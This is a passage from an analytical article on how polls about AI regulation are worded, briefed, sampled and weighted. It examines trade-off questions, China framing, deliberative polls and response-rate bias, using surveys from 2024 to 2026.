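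| Fox News, May 2026 | Protect public interests, even if that slows innovation | Promote innovation, even if that increases risks to the public | 80% to 19% |

The three majorities are almost the same size, although they support different things. Gallup did not tell respondents which rules it meant, and Vigers and Lall acknowledge that the poll did not explore this. One person may have thought of a law against leaking medical records and another of a licence for every large model. Since 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to some rules, the 80% mostly wanted to keep something almost nobody opposes. The word "maintain" also makes the result weak evidence of support for any new law.

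Gallup's options are also uneven in strength. Respondents could accept somewhat slower development or demand the greatest possible speed. Those who wanted AI to develop a little faster than now, with slightly fewer rules, had to choose one of two positions they didn't hold or say they were unsure.

The cautious option in the Axios Harris question is hard to object to because it involves getting something right the first time. It also sounds like a general rule for doing good work, so a person could choose it without thinking much about AI. Support for it ranged from 63% among millennials to 91% among baby boomers.

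The full wording published by Fox News (2026) is better balanced, because each option is a short phrase with one drawback and the pollsters rotated the order. However, one drawback is slower innovation and the other is danger to the respondent and everyone else. Innovation can also be in the public interest, so people who expect AI to cure diseases may have had trouble telling the two options apart.

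The same Fox poll asked voters whether welfare programmes should give priority to preventing fraud, even if some eligible people lost benefits, or to ensuring benefits for those eligible, even if that allowed some fraud. They chose benefits by 56% to 43%, so "even if" clauses on both sides do not always produce an 80% majority. Voters may disagree more about welfare than about AI, but the welfare question, unlike the AI question, also names a concrete loss on each side.

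None of these pollsters asked a random half of the sample the same question without the clauses, so nobody can tell how the clauses affected the answers. They may have increased support for caution, because telling people that innovation "increases risks to the public" gives them a reason to reject it, and that may have had more effect than the mention of slower innovation.

The length of the delay also matters, since "more slowly" could mean a month or a decade. A pollster could ask about safety tests for AI that designs medicines, and tell each random third of the sample that the tests would delay new treatments by a different amount, either six months, two years or ten years. If support fell from 80% to 45% as the delay grew, the poll would show roughly how long a delay people would accept. If support stayed at 80%, respondents were probably paying little attention to the delay.

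Some respondents will not believe a clause saying that strict rules would slow AI development. They may think that good rules would speed it up by making people trust AI. A follow-up question asking respondents what they expect strict rules to do would show how many weighed the slowdown and how many dismissed it.

### When the cost is losing to China

The drawback of strict rules that pollsters mention most often is losing ground to China, because politicians who oppose such rules use the same argument. Swartz cites President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House adviser David Sacks as examples. In Change Research's April 2026 survey, a majority of registered voters still preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead as a result. More Republicans favoured such rules than opposed them.

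A year earlier, the firm had asked 2,299 voters about stricter rules that would make American companies less competitive globally. Majorities in every party supported those rules, and a majority of all voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. Many people evidently want both stricter rules and an American lead, and asking about only one would not reveal the conflict between them.

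In POLITICO's *Poll*, from May 2026, the China argument had the most effect among Trump voters. Respondents chose between giving priority to safe and well-regulated AI, even if China developed faster, and beating China, even if that meant fewer safeguards. The 2024 Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement split evenly, 42% to 42%, while 54% of his other voters chose safety. Both groups were much more evenly divided than the Republicans in Fox's May poll, 77% of whom put public interests before innovation. The two polls used different samples and wording, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many Trump supporters are more concerned about falling behind China than about slowing innovation.

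A survey question can mention China without presenting falling behind it as a drawback of caution. In June 2024, according to TIME, the AI Policy Institute asked voters whether the US should use its advantage to prevent anyone from building a powerful AI system, or build one as fast as possible to outpace China. Voters preferred the first option by 50% to 23%. But that option also included stopping China, so voters could choose caution without accepting that the US would fall behind.

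A clause about losing the lead also works only if respondents think their country has one. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that only 12% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June thought the United States was more advanced in AI than China. Thirty-six percent thought China was ahead, 18% thought they were about equal and 33% weren't sure. So for most people, "even if we lose our lead" may describe a loss that has already happened. "Even if China's AI becomes better than ours, or stays better" would be clumsier but would make sense to everyone.

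### How important is leadership?

Other polls ask how important American leadership in AI is without asking what people would give up for it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a survey in which 2,000 adults rated the importance of that leadership from 0 to 10. Thirty-seven percent gave it a 10, and 72% gave it at least a 6. RAND concluded that the public gave "a resounding yes" to the view that AI is a competition the country must win.

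Pew's result may be closer to RAND's than the two summaries suggest. In Pew's survey, 43% said that it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too or not at all important. If Pew had counted "somewhat important", it could have reported 77%, slightly more than RAND's 72%. Both of these figures include many people with mild views, such as those who answered 6 out of 10 in RAND's survey.

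Rating several goals on the same scale is more informative. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Ortutay and Sanders report that slightly under half said so about competing with China. These ratings rank the two goals but don't show which one people would choose if they conflicted. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% wanted to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. If everyone answered both questions, at least 59% held both views, so a politician who cites the 79% as evidence against regulation is probably counting many people who favour it.

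### Asking the same question twice

One poll tried to measure the effect of the China argument directly. America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) reports an online survey of 2,000 registered voters that McLaughlin & Associates conducted from 11 to 14 May 2024. The project is an initiative of Gingrich 360 and describes its aim as finding issues and language that "resonate with and mobilize" voters.

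The poll took four steps:

1. Respondents chose between policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" and policies that limit its development.
2. They read that slowing AI in the United States could lead to China and its Communist Party becoming the world leader, and said which was the greater risk to Americans' safety. Forty-three percent chose China's leadership and 36% chose rapid American development.
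3. They said how far they trusted the Chinese Communist Party to obey international limits on AI. Seventy-four percent did not trust it.
4. They answered the first question again, now beginning with the word "Now".

Support for limits fell from 66% to 50% and support for rapid development rose from 19% to 33%, so the net slower score dropped from +47 to +17. The project reported that 14% of Americans had changed their opinion in favour of rapid development, but this is the net change. If some people moved in the other direction, more than 14% must have switched to rapid development.

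The result mixes persuasion with an order effect. Some respondents may have found an argument convincing and changed their minds for good. Others may have had China in mind only because they had just answered two questions about it, and would have returned to their first answer by the next day. Some may have wanted to be consistent after saying that China was the greater risk. Respondents who hear the same question again, with "Now" added at the start, may also suspect that the pollster expects a different answer.

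The third step strengthened the argument. An international agreement is the obvious way to slow AI without helping China, and respondents had just considered a reason to think it would fail. They heard no counterargument, such as that it might be possible to check whether China was keeping its promises.

To separate these effects, the pollster should have randomly divided the sample into three groups and asked each person the policy question only once. The first group would answer it before the China questions, and the second would answer it after them. The third would answer it after a question that mentions China without claiming that slowing down would help China, such as which country is more advanced. The difference between the first two groups would measure the full effect of the China questions. Comparing the second and third would show how much of that effect came from the argument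 rather than the mention of China. The pollster would have to interview people again later to find out whether the change lasted.

America's New Majority Project says that the threat from China "can soften support for restrictions" but that rapid development remains a minority position. This is a fair summary, since respondents still favored limits by 17 points after two questions about the danger from China.

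The published figures also show who moved.

| Generation | As quickly as possible, first and second time | Limits, first and second time | Net slower score, first and second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 34%, 35% | 55%, 53% | +21, +18 |
| Millennials | 25%, 33% | 60%, 50% | +35, +17 |
| Gen X | 16%, 36% | 65%, 46% | +49, +10 |
| Baby boomers and older | 14%, 30% | 73%, 52% | +59, +22 |

The youngest voters hardly moved, and the oldest moved by 37 points. If the repetition alone had caused the shift, it probably wouldn't depend so heavily on age. A more likely explanation is that older people care more about China. Only 23% of Gen Z thought Chinese leadership was the greater risk, compared with 49% of boomers. In Pew's survey, 26% of adults under 30 and 56% of those aged 65 and over called American leadership in AI extremely or very important.

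Two Fox News polls could support opposite claims about which generation worries more about AI, depending on the cost of caution that each question named. In December 2025, the alternative to a careful approach was rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, and Fox News reported that voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to favour caution. In May 2026, the alternative was faster innovation, and Fox News (2026) found that 66% of voters under 30 put the public interest first, compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over.

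### A cost that many respondents would welcome

The best-known dispute over a trade-off question is about jobs, not China. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports on several surveys by Blue Rose Research, a firm that also tests which political messages win support for Democrats. On 11 March 2026 the firm asked 6,594 people from online panels which of two aims the government should give higher priority as AI grows.

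| | Workers | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| The government would | Fund new jobs and basic benefits for workers who lose their jobs to AI | Give American tech companies incentives to keep innovating, so that America outcompetes the world |
| Even if | This limits how much those companies can profit from AI | This lets companies profit while eliminating American jobs |
| Share choosing it | 58% | 20% |

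The other 22% were not sure. Half of Trump voters chose the workers' side, and 24% chose the companies' side.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes technological progress, attacked the survey that month. Its *Polling as Propaganda* argues that the question presents a false choice between workers and companies and leaves out evidence that more productive technology raises living standards over time. ITIF says we learn "nothing about what people actually want from AI policy" from the answers.

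ITIF is right that the pair is lopsided, and another question in the same survey shows why. Fifty-five percent of respondents said that tech companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should pay for the jobs it eliminates, while 24% wanted companies to profit as much as the market allows. The workers' side therefore combines a benefit with a "cost", limited profits, that many respondents would welcome, while the companies' side combines a benefit remote from daily life with a cost that could fall on the respondent.

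But ITIF goes too far in saying that the result means nothing. Blue Rose probably exaggerated a real preference. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important for the government to protect the country's workers, and that question did not mention company profits.

Some of ITIF's other objections are weaker. It says the poll primed respondents with talk of an economy "already rigged for the elite" and presented their agreement as a finding. The sentence it quotes comes from the summary Blue Rose wrote for its readers. The 64% who called the country rigged did so in a separate survey three months earlier, in answer to a question that also offered "mostly fair for everyone". ITIF also accuses Blue Rose of burying the finding that Americans are almost evenly split between optimism (44%) and pessimism (41%) about AI's development. It doesn't mention that, on the same slide,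 18% were optimistic about AI's long-term effect on society and 39% were pessimistic.

Blue Rose does not appear to have replied in public. Press coverage made the question look even more one-sided. Gizmodo reported that people had chosen between "help for American workers who lose their jobs to AI" and incentives for tech companies. It kept the "even if" clause in the companies' option but left out the one in the workers' option.

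### Writing a fair pair

The options should be about equally long and equally specific. A longer description has more room for reasons, and an example such as bioweapons can sway respondents more than a general phrase such as "additional regulation". If one option names a particular danger, the other should name a particular benefit or loss. The pollster should also rotate the order of the options.

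Each option also needs a cost that its own supporters would regret. Pollsters can check this by asking test respondents, before they see the pair, whether each cost would be good or bad. If most of them welcome it, as most people seem to welcome limits on tech companies' profits, it doesn't work as a cost. The costs should also be plausible. An opponent of strict rules should write or approve the case for light rules, and a supporter should do the same for the case for strict rules, so that neither can complain that the pollster chose a weak version of the argument.

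A survey needs a middle option when many people hold a view between the two extremes. The headline of the September poll by CBS News was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and a choice between stopping and continuing could not have shown that. The middle option should be an actual policy with costs. Nearly everyone would choose "a balance of safety and innovation", but lawmakers wouldn't learn which policy people want. "Not sure" should be a separate answer, so that people without an opinion don't end up in the middle.

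The following is an untested example, with 25 words in each of the three policies:

> Which of these comes closest to your view?
>
> *Companies should have to pass a government safety test before releasing a powerful AI model, even if useful products reach the public a year later.*
>
> *Companies should have to pass a government test only for the most dangerous abilities, even if some products come later and some faults go undetected.*
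>
> *Companies should be free to release a powerful AI model once their own tests are complete, even if some serious faults reach the public undetected.*
>
> *Not sure*

The middle policy may win partly because it is in the middle. The pollster could test this by leaving it out for a random half of the sample and seeing which other policies gain support. A second experiment, again for a random half, could give the cost as losing ground to China instead of a year's delay. If the result changed much, the pollster should publish both figures with the full wording of each cost, because neither would measure support for safety tests in general.

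## Giving respondents information and arguments before they answer

Even a clause about a one-year delay tells respondents something they may not have considered. There is a good case for telling them much more. In the summer of 2025, 31% of American adults had read or heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the questionnaire and results of a University of Maryland survey. These people can still say whether the government should license large models, but their answers may change once they hear what a licence would cost.

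Whoever briefs respondents decides what they hear, which can skew their answers. In the poll by America's New Majority Project, net support for slower AI development fell by 30 points after just two questions about China.

### Opinion now and opinion after learning more

A poll without a briefing measures current opinion. A senator who wants to know how voters would react to next week's vote on an AI bill needs this kind of poll, because most voters won't study the subject first. Briefing respondents before they answer lets a poll estimate what people would think if they learned more. This suits an official who is choosing between ways of testing AI models and wants to know which the public would accept once it understood them.

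Neither kind predicts opinion after a long public debate. In a real debate, people learn from advertisements, party leaders and friends rather than from a balanced briefing, and they often hear only one side.

Pollsters can easily present the opinions of people who have been given information and arguments as those of the general public. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a press release from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, refers in its headline to Republicans and Democrats in general, but its figures come from people who had just worked through a 20-minute survey on the subject. The release explains this near the end, but the headline would be more accurate if it said that respondents had first heard both sides.

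### Definitions, lists and optional material

At a minimum, a pollster can provide a definition. If it covers only what the AI can do, it gives respondents little reason to favour one policy over another.

A list of benefits and risks, like those the Future of Life Institute had people rate in 2025, is more likely to influence answers. Rating each item makes people think about it, so the list needs about as many benefits as risks. They should also be of similar weight, since five minor conveniences don't balance five catastrophes. To measure the effect of a list, a pollster can put it before the policy question for a random half of the sample and after it for the rest. This doesn't lengthen the survey, since everyone answers the same questions.

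The effect of optional material, such as the expert videos in the Prolific survey on a pause, is harder to judge. People who choose to watch are probably more interested to begin with, so watchers and non-watchers might have answered just as differently without the videos.

### The Maryland policy simulation

The Program for Public Consultation has respondents hear a case and then vote, rather as a legislator might. Between 30 July and 7 August 2025, 1,202 adults from opt-in panels took its survey on AI, which went as follows:

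1. Respondents read a briefing. It described benefits of AI, such as earlier detection of tumours, and problems, such as biased decisions and fake videos. It also mentioned experts who fear that AI could escape human control, and others who find such fears exaggerated.
2. They read a description of a proposal.
3. For most proposals, they read arguments for and against, one at a time, and rated how convincing each one was.
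4. They read the proposal again and rated it from 0 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (very acceptable), with 5 meaning "just tolerable".
5. They said whether they favoured or opposed it.

Experts from each side of the debate reviewed the text beforehand to check that the briefing was accurate and balanced and that the arguments were the strongest each side had. The press release does not name the experts.

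The survey covered six proposals, and its longest part was about a compulsory test for new AI programs that make important decisions about people, for example on loans, medical claims or jobs. A program that failed could not go into general use. Respondents rated ten arguments about this proposal in the order shown here, left to right and top to bottom.

| Argument for testing | Convincing | Argument against testing | Convincing |
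|---|---|---|---|
| Government should prevent mass harm, as it does with new drugs | 83% | Government should step in only after clear evidence of a problem | 60% |
| Companies cut corners on safety to beat competitors | 84% | Industry can develop tests faster than government | 64% |
| A fraud-detection program wrongly accused thousands of people | 84% | Existing laws already make companies liable | 62% |
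| Health insurers used AI to reject valid claims | 82% | Companies that harm customers will lose them | 59% |
| Many AI programs treat some groups worse than others | 77% | Officials would build their own bias into the tests | 69% |

In the end, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it. Support was similar among Republicans (84%) and Democrats (81%) but lower among independents (63%), who had heard the least about AI beforehand.

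At least 48% of the sample must have found the argument about biased officials convincing and still voted for testing. Steven Kull, the program's director, concludes that the public is wary of regulation but warier of unconstrained AI. His interpretation is reasonable, but acquiescence could produce the same pattern. Majorities found each of the survey's 26 arguments convincing, including those that contradicted each other. The share who chose "very convincing" separates the two sides better. In the table, that share averages 41% for the arguments in favor of testing and 21% for the arguments against it.

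Only 70% rated the testing proposal above "just tolerable", so at least 9% voted for it despite rating it "just tolerable" or lower.

Despite the expert review, the text seems to favour testing slightly. Three of the supporting arguments describe AI programs that harmed people by accusing them of fraud, refusing their medical claims or turning down their loans. None of the opposing arguments describes a patient who had to wait for a useful program because of a test. For every proposal that came with arguments, respondents read a supporting argument first. Just before voting, they reread what the tests were meant to achieve, but not what they would cost. A different text might have produced a smaller majority, but the survey used only one version, so the size of the effect is unknown.

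Respondents also read in the briefing that long-term concerns would come up again, but the only later proposal that touches on them is a treaty on autonomous weapons. None of the six proposals would slow AI development or restrict superhuman AI. The results are therefore evidence of what an informed public thinks of rules for particular uses of AI, but not of what it would think of a pause.

### The same proposals without a briefing

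The survey didn't ask respondents for their positions before the briefing, so it can't show whether anyone changed their mind. The closest available comparison is the same team's February 2026 national survey of 2,509 adults, reported in Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026). That survey asked briefly about five of the six proposals, without a briefing or arguments. The team had also run a simulation in March 2024, in which the Program for Public Consultation surveyed 3,610 registered voters.

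| Proposal | Simulation, 2024 | Simulation, 2025 | Short question, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test new decision-making AI before use | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Let the government audit such AI already in use | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Make companies disclose training data on request | 72% | 74% | None reported |
| Label deepfakes (realistic AI-generated fakes) | 83% | 80% | 86% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84% | 80% | 82% |
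| Negotiate a treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision | 81% | 74% | 79% |

Support for the five comparable proposals averaged 78% in the 2025 simulation and 80% in the short survey. Given the program's reported margins, chance could explain differences of up to about 3.5 points. Support for labels and the weapons treaty was lower in the simulation by more than that, perhaps because respondents had read arguments against them or had read about stricter proposals. The treaty in the simulation would also have let a United Nations agency inspect American weapons, which the short question didn't mention. Support for the treaty fell by 7 points between the two simulations, so a 5-point gap between surveys from different years could easily have a cause other than the briefing.

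Support for a new federal AI agency shows a similar gap. The Fulcrum reports that 74% supported one in the 2024 simulation, compared with 80% in the short survey two years later.

The short questions also gave respondents information. Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battleground?* (2026) gives the wording used in state and district surveys. The introduction to the testing proposal says that it would ensure privacy protections and prevent unintended bias, and mentions no drawbacks.

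The team's choice of questions weakens the comparison further. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) explains that the 2026 surveys used policies that had won support from both parties in earlier simulations. If a briefing had turned people against some other AI policy, that policy would not have been on the list. So the similar averages suggest that briefings make little difference to support for policies that are popular with informed respondents, but they can't show how often a briefing makes a popular policy unpopular.

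### An experiment with briefing packets

A split-ballot experiment is a better way to measure the effect of a briefing. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* to test whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it. Between January and May 2026, they used Prolific to recruit Americans with no background in computer science, and they analysed 815 responses.

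Each participant answered questions before and after reading a seven- or eight-page packet of three articles. Four of the packets were neutral explanations, two of large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and two of systems that recommend films or products. For each subject, one packet described the AI in human-like terms and the other avoided them. For example, one version said nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

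A fifth group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Hou and colleagues included these articles to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all.

The questions covered five subjects: who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well testing can make it safe, and whether its effect on society is good or bad. The table shows the average change on three of these measures, each on a five-point scale.

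| Packet | AI's effect on society (higher = more positive) | Confidence in safety testing | Concern about losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
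| Catastrophic risks | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

Human-like wording made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues tested this with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data would be with and without an effect of wording. With the two subjects combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. Pollsters can probably worry less about whether a briefing says that AI "thinks" than about which facts it includes. Reading such language for months could still have an effect that one session didn't.

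The articles on catastrophic risks made participants more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Their concern about losing control seems to have fallen slightly, but this is because the questions changed. Beforehand, participants considered mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards they considered stronger ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Fewer people agree with stronger statements, so the average fell in every group.

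Comparing the groups solves this problem, because everybody faced the same change of questions:

effect of the briefing = (after − before, in the briefed group) − (after − before, in the comparison group)

Concern about losing control fell by 0.54 points on average among readers of the neutral packets and by 0.14 among readers of the risk packet. The risk articles therefore raised concern by about 0.4 points relative to the neutral ones, and they lowered ratings of AI's effect on society by 0.5 points. These estimates are rough, partly because a reading test excluded 3% of the risk group but up to 19% of the others, so the remaining participants may not be fully comparable. The experiment also didn't include questions about speed or regulation, and someone who becomes gloomier about AI may want stricter rules or may decide that rules won't help.

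### A talk on extinction

A live event can also shift opinions, but it is harder to tell why. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk that March. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

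About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey before and after. These respondents chose one of seven bands for the probability that, if companies could develop AI largely unimpeded, it would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher band, six moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same one. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine moved up and none moved down. Among the ten self-described experts, none moved up and two moved down.

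Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. These figures are the midpoints of two neighbouring bands, so the median can jump a whole band when a few people cross the boundary. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The study had no control group, and the speaker helped to write it. People who had just listened to him may have felt some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. The audience was also far from typical, since 93% agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The study is reasonable evidence that an hour of argument can change the views of newcomers who are interested enough to attend. It can't show how the same hour would affect a random sample of the public, or whether the change lasted a week.

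### Deliberative polls

Deliberative polls give participants the most information and time. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s (*DeliberationBench*, 2026). Organisers first poll a random sample. Participants then read balanced materials, discuss the proposals in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and answer the poll again. Fishkin and his colleagues have often found large changes in average opinion, as well as gains in knowledge.

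*Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes how this works online. The organisers randomly assign people to groups of about 5 to 12, which software moderates. Each group discusses several proposals, with a summary of the arguments for and against each, and then drafts and ranks questions for the experts.

Unlike readers of a fixed briefing, participants can ask about something the organisers left out. But they also influence one another. If one persuasive person can sway a room, its members' answers are no longer independent, and the results are less precise than the number of participants suggests. For rooms of *m* people whose answers have a correlation of *r*, the usual formula is:

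design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

If each room has ten people and the correlation between answers within a room is 0.05, the design effect is 1.45, so 202 participants would provide about as much information as 139 independent respondents. The correlation of 0.05 is invented, but organisers can calculate the real one from their data.

In October 2025, Stanford held a deliberative poll with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, they discussed a Colorado law on the use of AI to make decisions about people in areas such as employment, healthcare and housing. Control groups of 273 Americans and 67 Coloradans allowed the lab to separate the effect of the discussions from that of the news. All these groups are small, so comparing participants' final answers with those of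 the control groups would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points nationally and 18 in Colorado, even if participants in the same discussion room didn't influence each other. Comparing each person's answers before and after should reduce these margins, because much of the variation between people cancels out.

Learning more about AI doesn't always make people more cautious. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* summarises a deliberative experiment with a control group, by Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, in which participants learned about specific uses of AI in decision-making and became more supportive of using it. Readers of the risk packet moved in the opposite direction, as one would expect if the content of a briefing matters more than its length.

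Events without a control group are harder to interpret. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes online discussions in which participants said whether they supported a policy, evaluated its clauses one by one, and then answered again. Support rose every time, which the paper treats as basic evidence of deliberation. Support may have risen because people understood the policy better, because they had grown attached to something they had spent time on, or because they felt that the organisers hoped for a yes.

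### Testing a briefing for balance

No briefing is perfectly neutral, but a pollster can check how much its slant matters.

- **Have both sides review the text.** A supporter and an opponent of strict rules should each write or approve their own side's arguments and comment on the factual background. They should also say what is missing, since a briefing can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the main cost of a policy. The pollster should ask them to sign off before anyone sees the results, and publish their names and any objections that remain.
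- **Randomise the order.** Half of the respondents should read the case for a proposal first and half the case against. If the two halves vote differently, the pollster should report both results as well as the average.
- **Keep an uninformed control group.** A random part of the sample should answer the policy questions before seeing any briefing. This also avoids asking anyone to vote twice. By the formula for split-ballot experiments, detecting a drop in support from 79% to 74% takes about 1,120 people in each group, even before allowing for the design effect. The Maryland survey would have needed nearly twice as many respondents.
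- **Publish the briefing.** Readers can then judge it for themselves, as they can with the Maryland questionnaire. *Public Consultations in Congressional Districts & States* describes a further step, in which the organisers invite all constituents to take the same simulation as the sample. Volunteers' answers shouldn't count towards the results, but their complaints may reveal a slant that the reviewers missed.

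A survey with enough respondents could also measure the effects of the facts and the arguments separately. One random group would get neither, another would get only the factual background, and a third would get both. If most of the change in answers came from the background, the pollster would know to check the background more carefully.

### Does informed opinion represent anyone?

Critics object that an informed majority doesn't represent the actual public. Hardly any Americans have read the Maryland briefing or questioned a panel of experts about AI, and those who have are no longer typical, even if they were when they started. A legislator who follows their advice will face voters who never heard the arguments and may not agree.

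Defenders reply that this difference is the purpose of the method. Most people have little reason to spend a weekend studying AI policy, because their one vote is unlikely to decide anything. A random sample can study it for everyone else, much as a jury hears evidence for the rest of the town. If the sample resembled the public at the start, its later views are an estimate of what the public would think with the same opportunity. Journalists can also report the participants' reasons for other people to consider.

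This is a good reply when the aim is to learn which policies would survive scrutiny, but it is less convincing when someone uses the result to claim that the public already supports a policy. The reply also assumes that there is one informed opinion, although two fair-minded organisers could write different briefings and get different majorities. To check this, a pollster could have two teams write briefings independently and give each briefing to a random half of the sample. If 78% supported a proposal after one briefing and 76% after the other, the result would probably not depend much on who wrote the text. If the figures were 78% and 55%, support would depend heavily on the briefing, and neither figure alone would be a reliable measure of informed opinion.

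## Drawing the sample and checking that answers are real opinions

Even when a question is well worded, how accurately the answers describe the public depends on how respondents entered the sample and whether they had an opinion before being asked. In online surveys, pollsters also have to check that respondents are real people.

### Where respondents come from

Probability panels recruit from randomly chosen homes. The research organisation NORC runs AmeriSpeak, the panel used for the AP-NORC polls, and picks households at random from a list covering about 97% of them. Its staff contact the chosen households by post, email, telephone and in person, according to AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026). NORC has met half of its panel members face to face. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a similar process for the American Trends Panel, which Pew used for its June survey on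 the AI race with China. Pew posts a letter with an incentive to random addresses and asks for the adult with the next birthday, so that the person in the household who most enjoys surveys can't volunteer instead.

Even so, most people never take part. Pew reports four rates for the June survey:

- 12% of the people it first approached answered a recruitment survey.
- 74% of those it then invited agreed to join the panel.
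- 40% of those who agreed were still active members in June.
- 86% of the active members it sampled completed the survey.

Multiplied together, these give a response rate of 3%. For AP-NORC's July 2026 poll, the rate was 7.4%. A low rate doesn't necessarily make a poll wrong, because the error also depends on how much the missing people differ:

nonresponse bias = (1 − response rate) × (share among people who respond − share among people who don't)

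If 64% of the people who respond to a poll think AI is developing too fast, but only 60% of the people who don't respond think so, a poll with a 7.4% response rate would overstate the public's share by 3.7 points. Raising the response rate to 50% would still leave the estimate 2 points too high. If the two groups agreed, there would be no bias, whatever the response rate. The pollster can't observe the share among people who don't respond, so they have to use weighting to narrow a gap without knowing its size.

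The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey recruited people by text message and through an online panel. Bryson Gillette describes all 2,000 respondents as "randomly selected", but its method note doesn't include the names of the lists or the number of people recruited from each. If the panel was opt-in, a random draw from it gave a known chance of selection to every volunteer but not to every American.

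The AI Policy Institute recruited its 1,007 likely voters through Cint Exchange, which supplies respondents from opt-in panels. Respondents have even more choice on paid crowdsourcing sites such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where researchers post individual tasks and members decide which ones to do.

### How a title or a payment can change the sample

Prolific's *Get paid to change the world* calls the site "entirely opt-in by design", and Prolific's *Earn money to help world-changing research* advises members to "choose tasks that spark your interest". A study's title therefore affects who takes it. Hou and colleagues listed their experiment on briefing packets as "Views of AI" and said that participants would read articles about the subject. This self-selection did little to bias their main comparisons, since all groups had responded to the same title, but it could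 greatly bias a poll that estimates public opinion.

Suppose 30% of a site's members worry about AI, and they are twice as likely as the others to click on a survey titled "Views of AI". They will make up 46% of the sample. If 80% of worried members and 40% of the others want slower development, the true figure for the site is 52%, but the poll result will be 58%.

The size of this effect is hypothetical, but some evidence suggests that a study's description affects who takes part. Sutton and Edlund, in *Assessing Self-Selection Bias as a Function of Experiment Title and Description*, varied the emotion that a psychology study appeared to be about. People who took part in the negative version reported more negative moods. A vague title, like the "survey about current attitudes" that Rethink Priorities advertised, reduces the problem.

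Pay can also affect who takes part, and Aksoy and Nevo (2025) found a significant effect in an experiment on Prolific. Prolific requires researchers to pay at least $8 an hour, so a six-minute poll can pay as little as 80 cents, which will tempt some people much more than others. Pew uses payments to make its sample more representative, offering between $5 and $20 and giving the larger amounts to people in hard-to-reach groups.

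### What weighting can repair

Weighting corrects the proportions of groups that the pollster has measured. If worried people of every age and education level were more likely to click on "Views of AI", weighting by age and education would leave the 58% almost unchanged.

Pollsters can reduce this risk by weighting by more traits. The AI Policy Institute weighted its June 2026 poll by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote. Pew also weights by internet use, religion, party and volunteering, among other things. It presumably includes volunteering because volunteers are more willing to take surveys.

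For its 2023 survey on Prolific, Rethink Priorities used a more elaborate method called multilevel regression and poststratification:

1. A statistical model estimates how answers vary with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state.
2. The model predicts the answer for every combination of those traits, relying on similar people where the sample has few or none of that exact kind.
3. The researchers average the predictions, counting each combination according to its share of the population.

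This can work well even with an unrepresentative sample, but it assumes that Prolific members resemble other people with the same traits. A 60-year-old Republican in Ohio who does surveys for money may know much more about AI than other Ohio Republicans his age.

Weighting cannot make up for people who are missing from the sample altogether. Rethink Priorities put support for a pause at 51%, and cites an estimate that about 7% of American adults never used the internet in 2021. If the 51% holds for everyone online, the national figure must lie between 47% (if nobody offline supports a pause) and 54% (if everyone offline does). Rethink Priorities also tried weights that included how often people went online, and its estimates barely changed.

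### Working out the design effect

Weighting has a price in precision, which readers can calculate for themselves. In the earlier example of a sample with too many graduates, each graduate counted as 0.67 of a person and each non-graduate as 1.5. The usual approximation is:

design effect = number of respondents × sum of squared weights / (sum of weights)²

With 600 graduates and 400 non-graduates, the design effect is 1.17, so these 1,000 people provide about as much information as a simple random sample of 857. Most pollsters don't publish their weights, but a reader can work backwards from the margin of error:

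design effect = (reported margin / margin for a simple random sample)²

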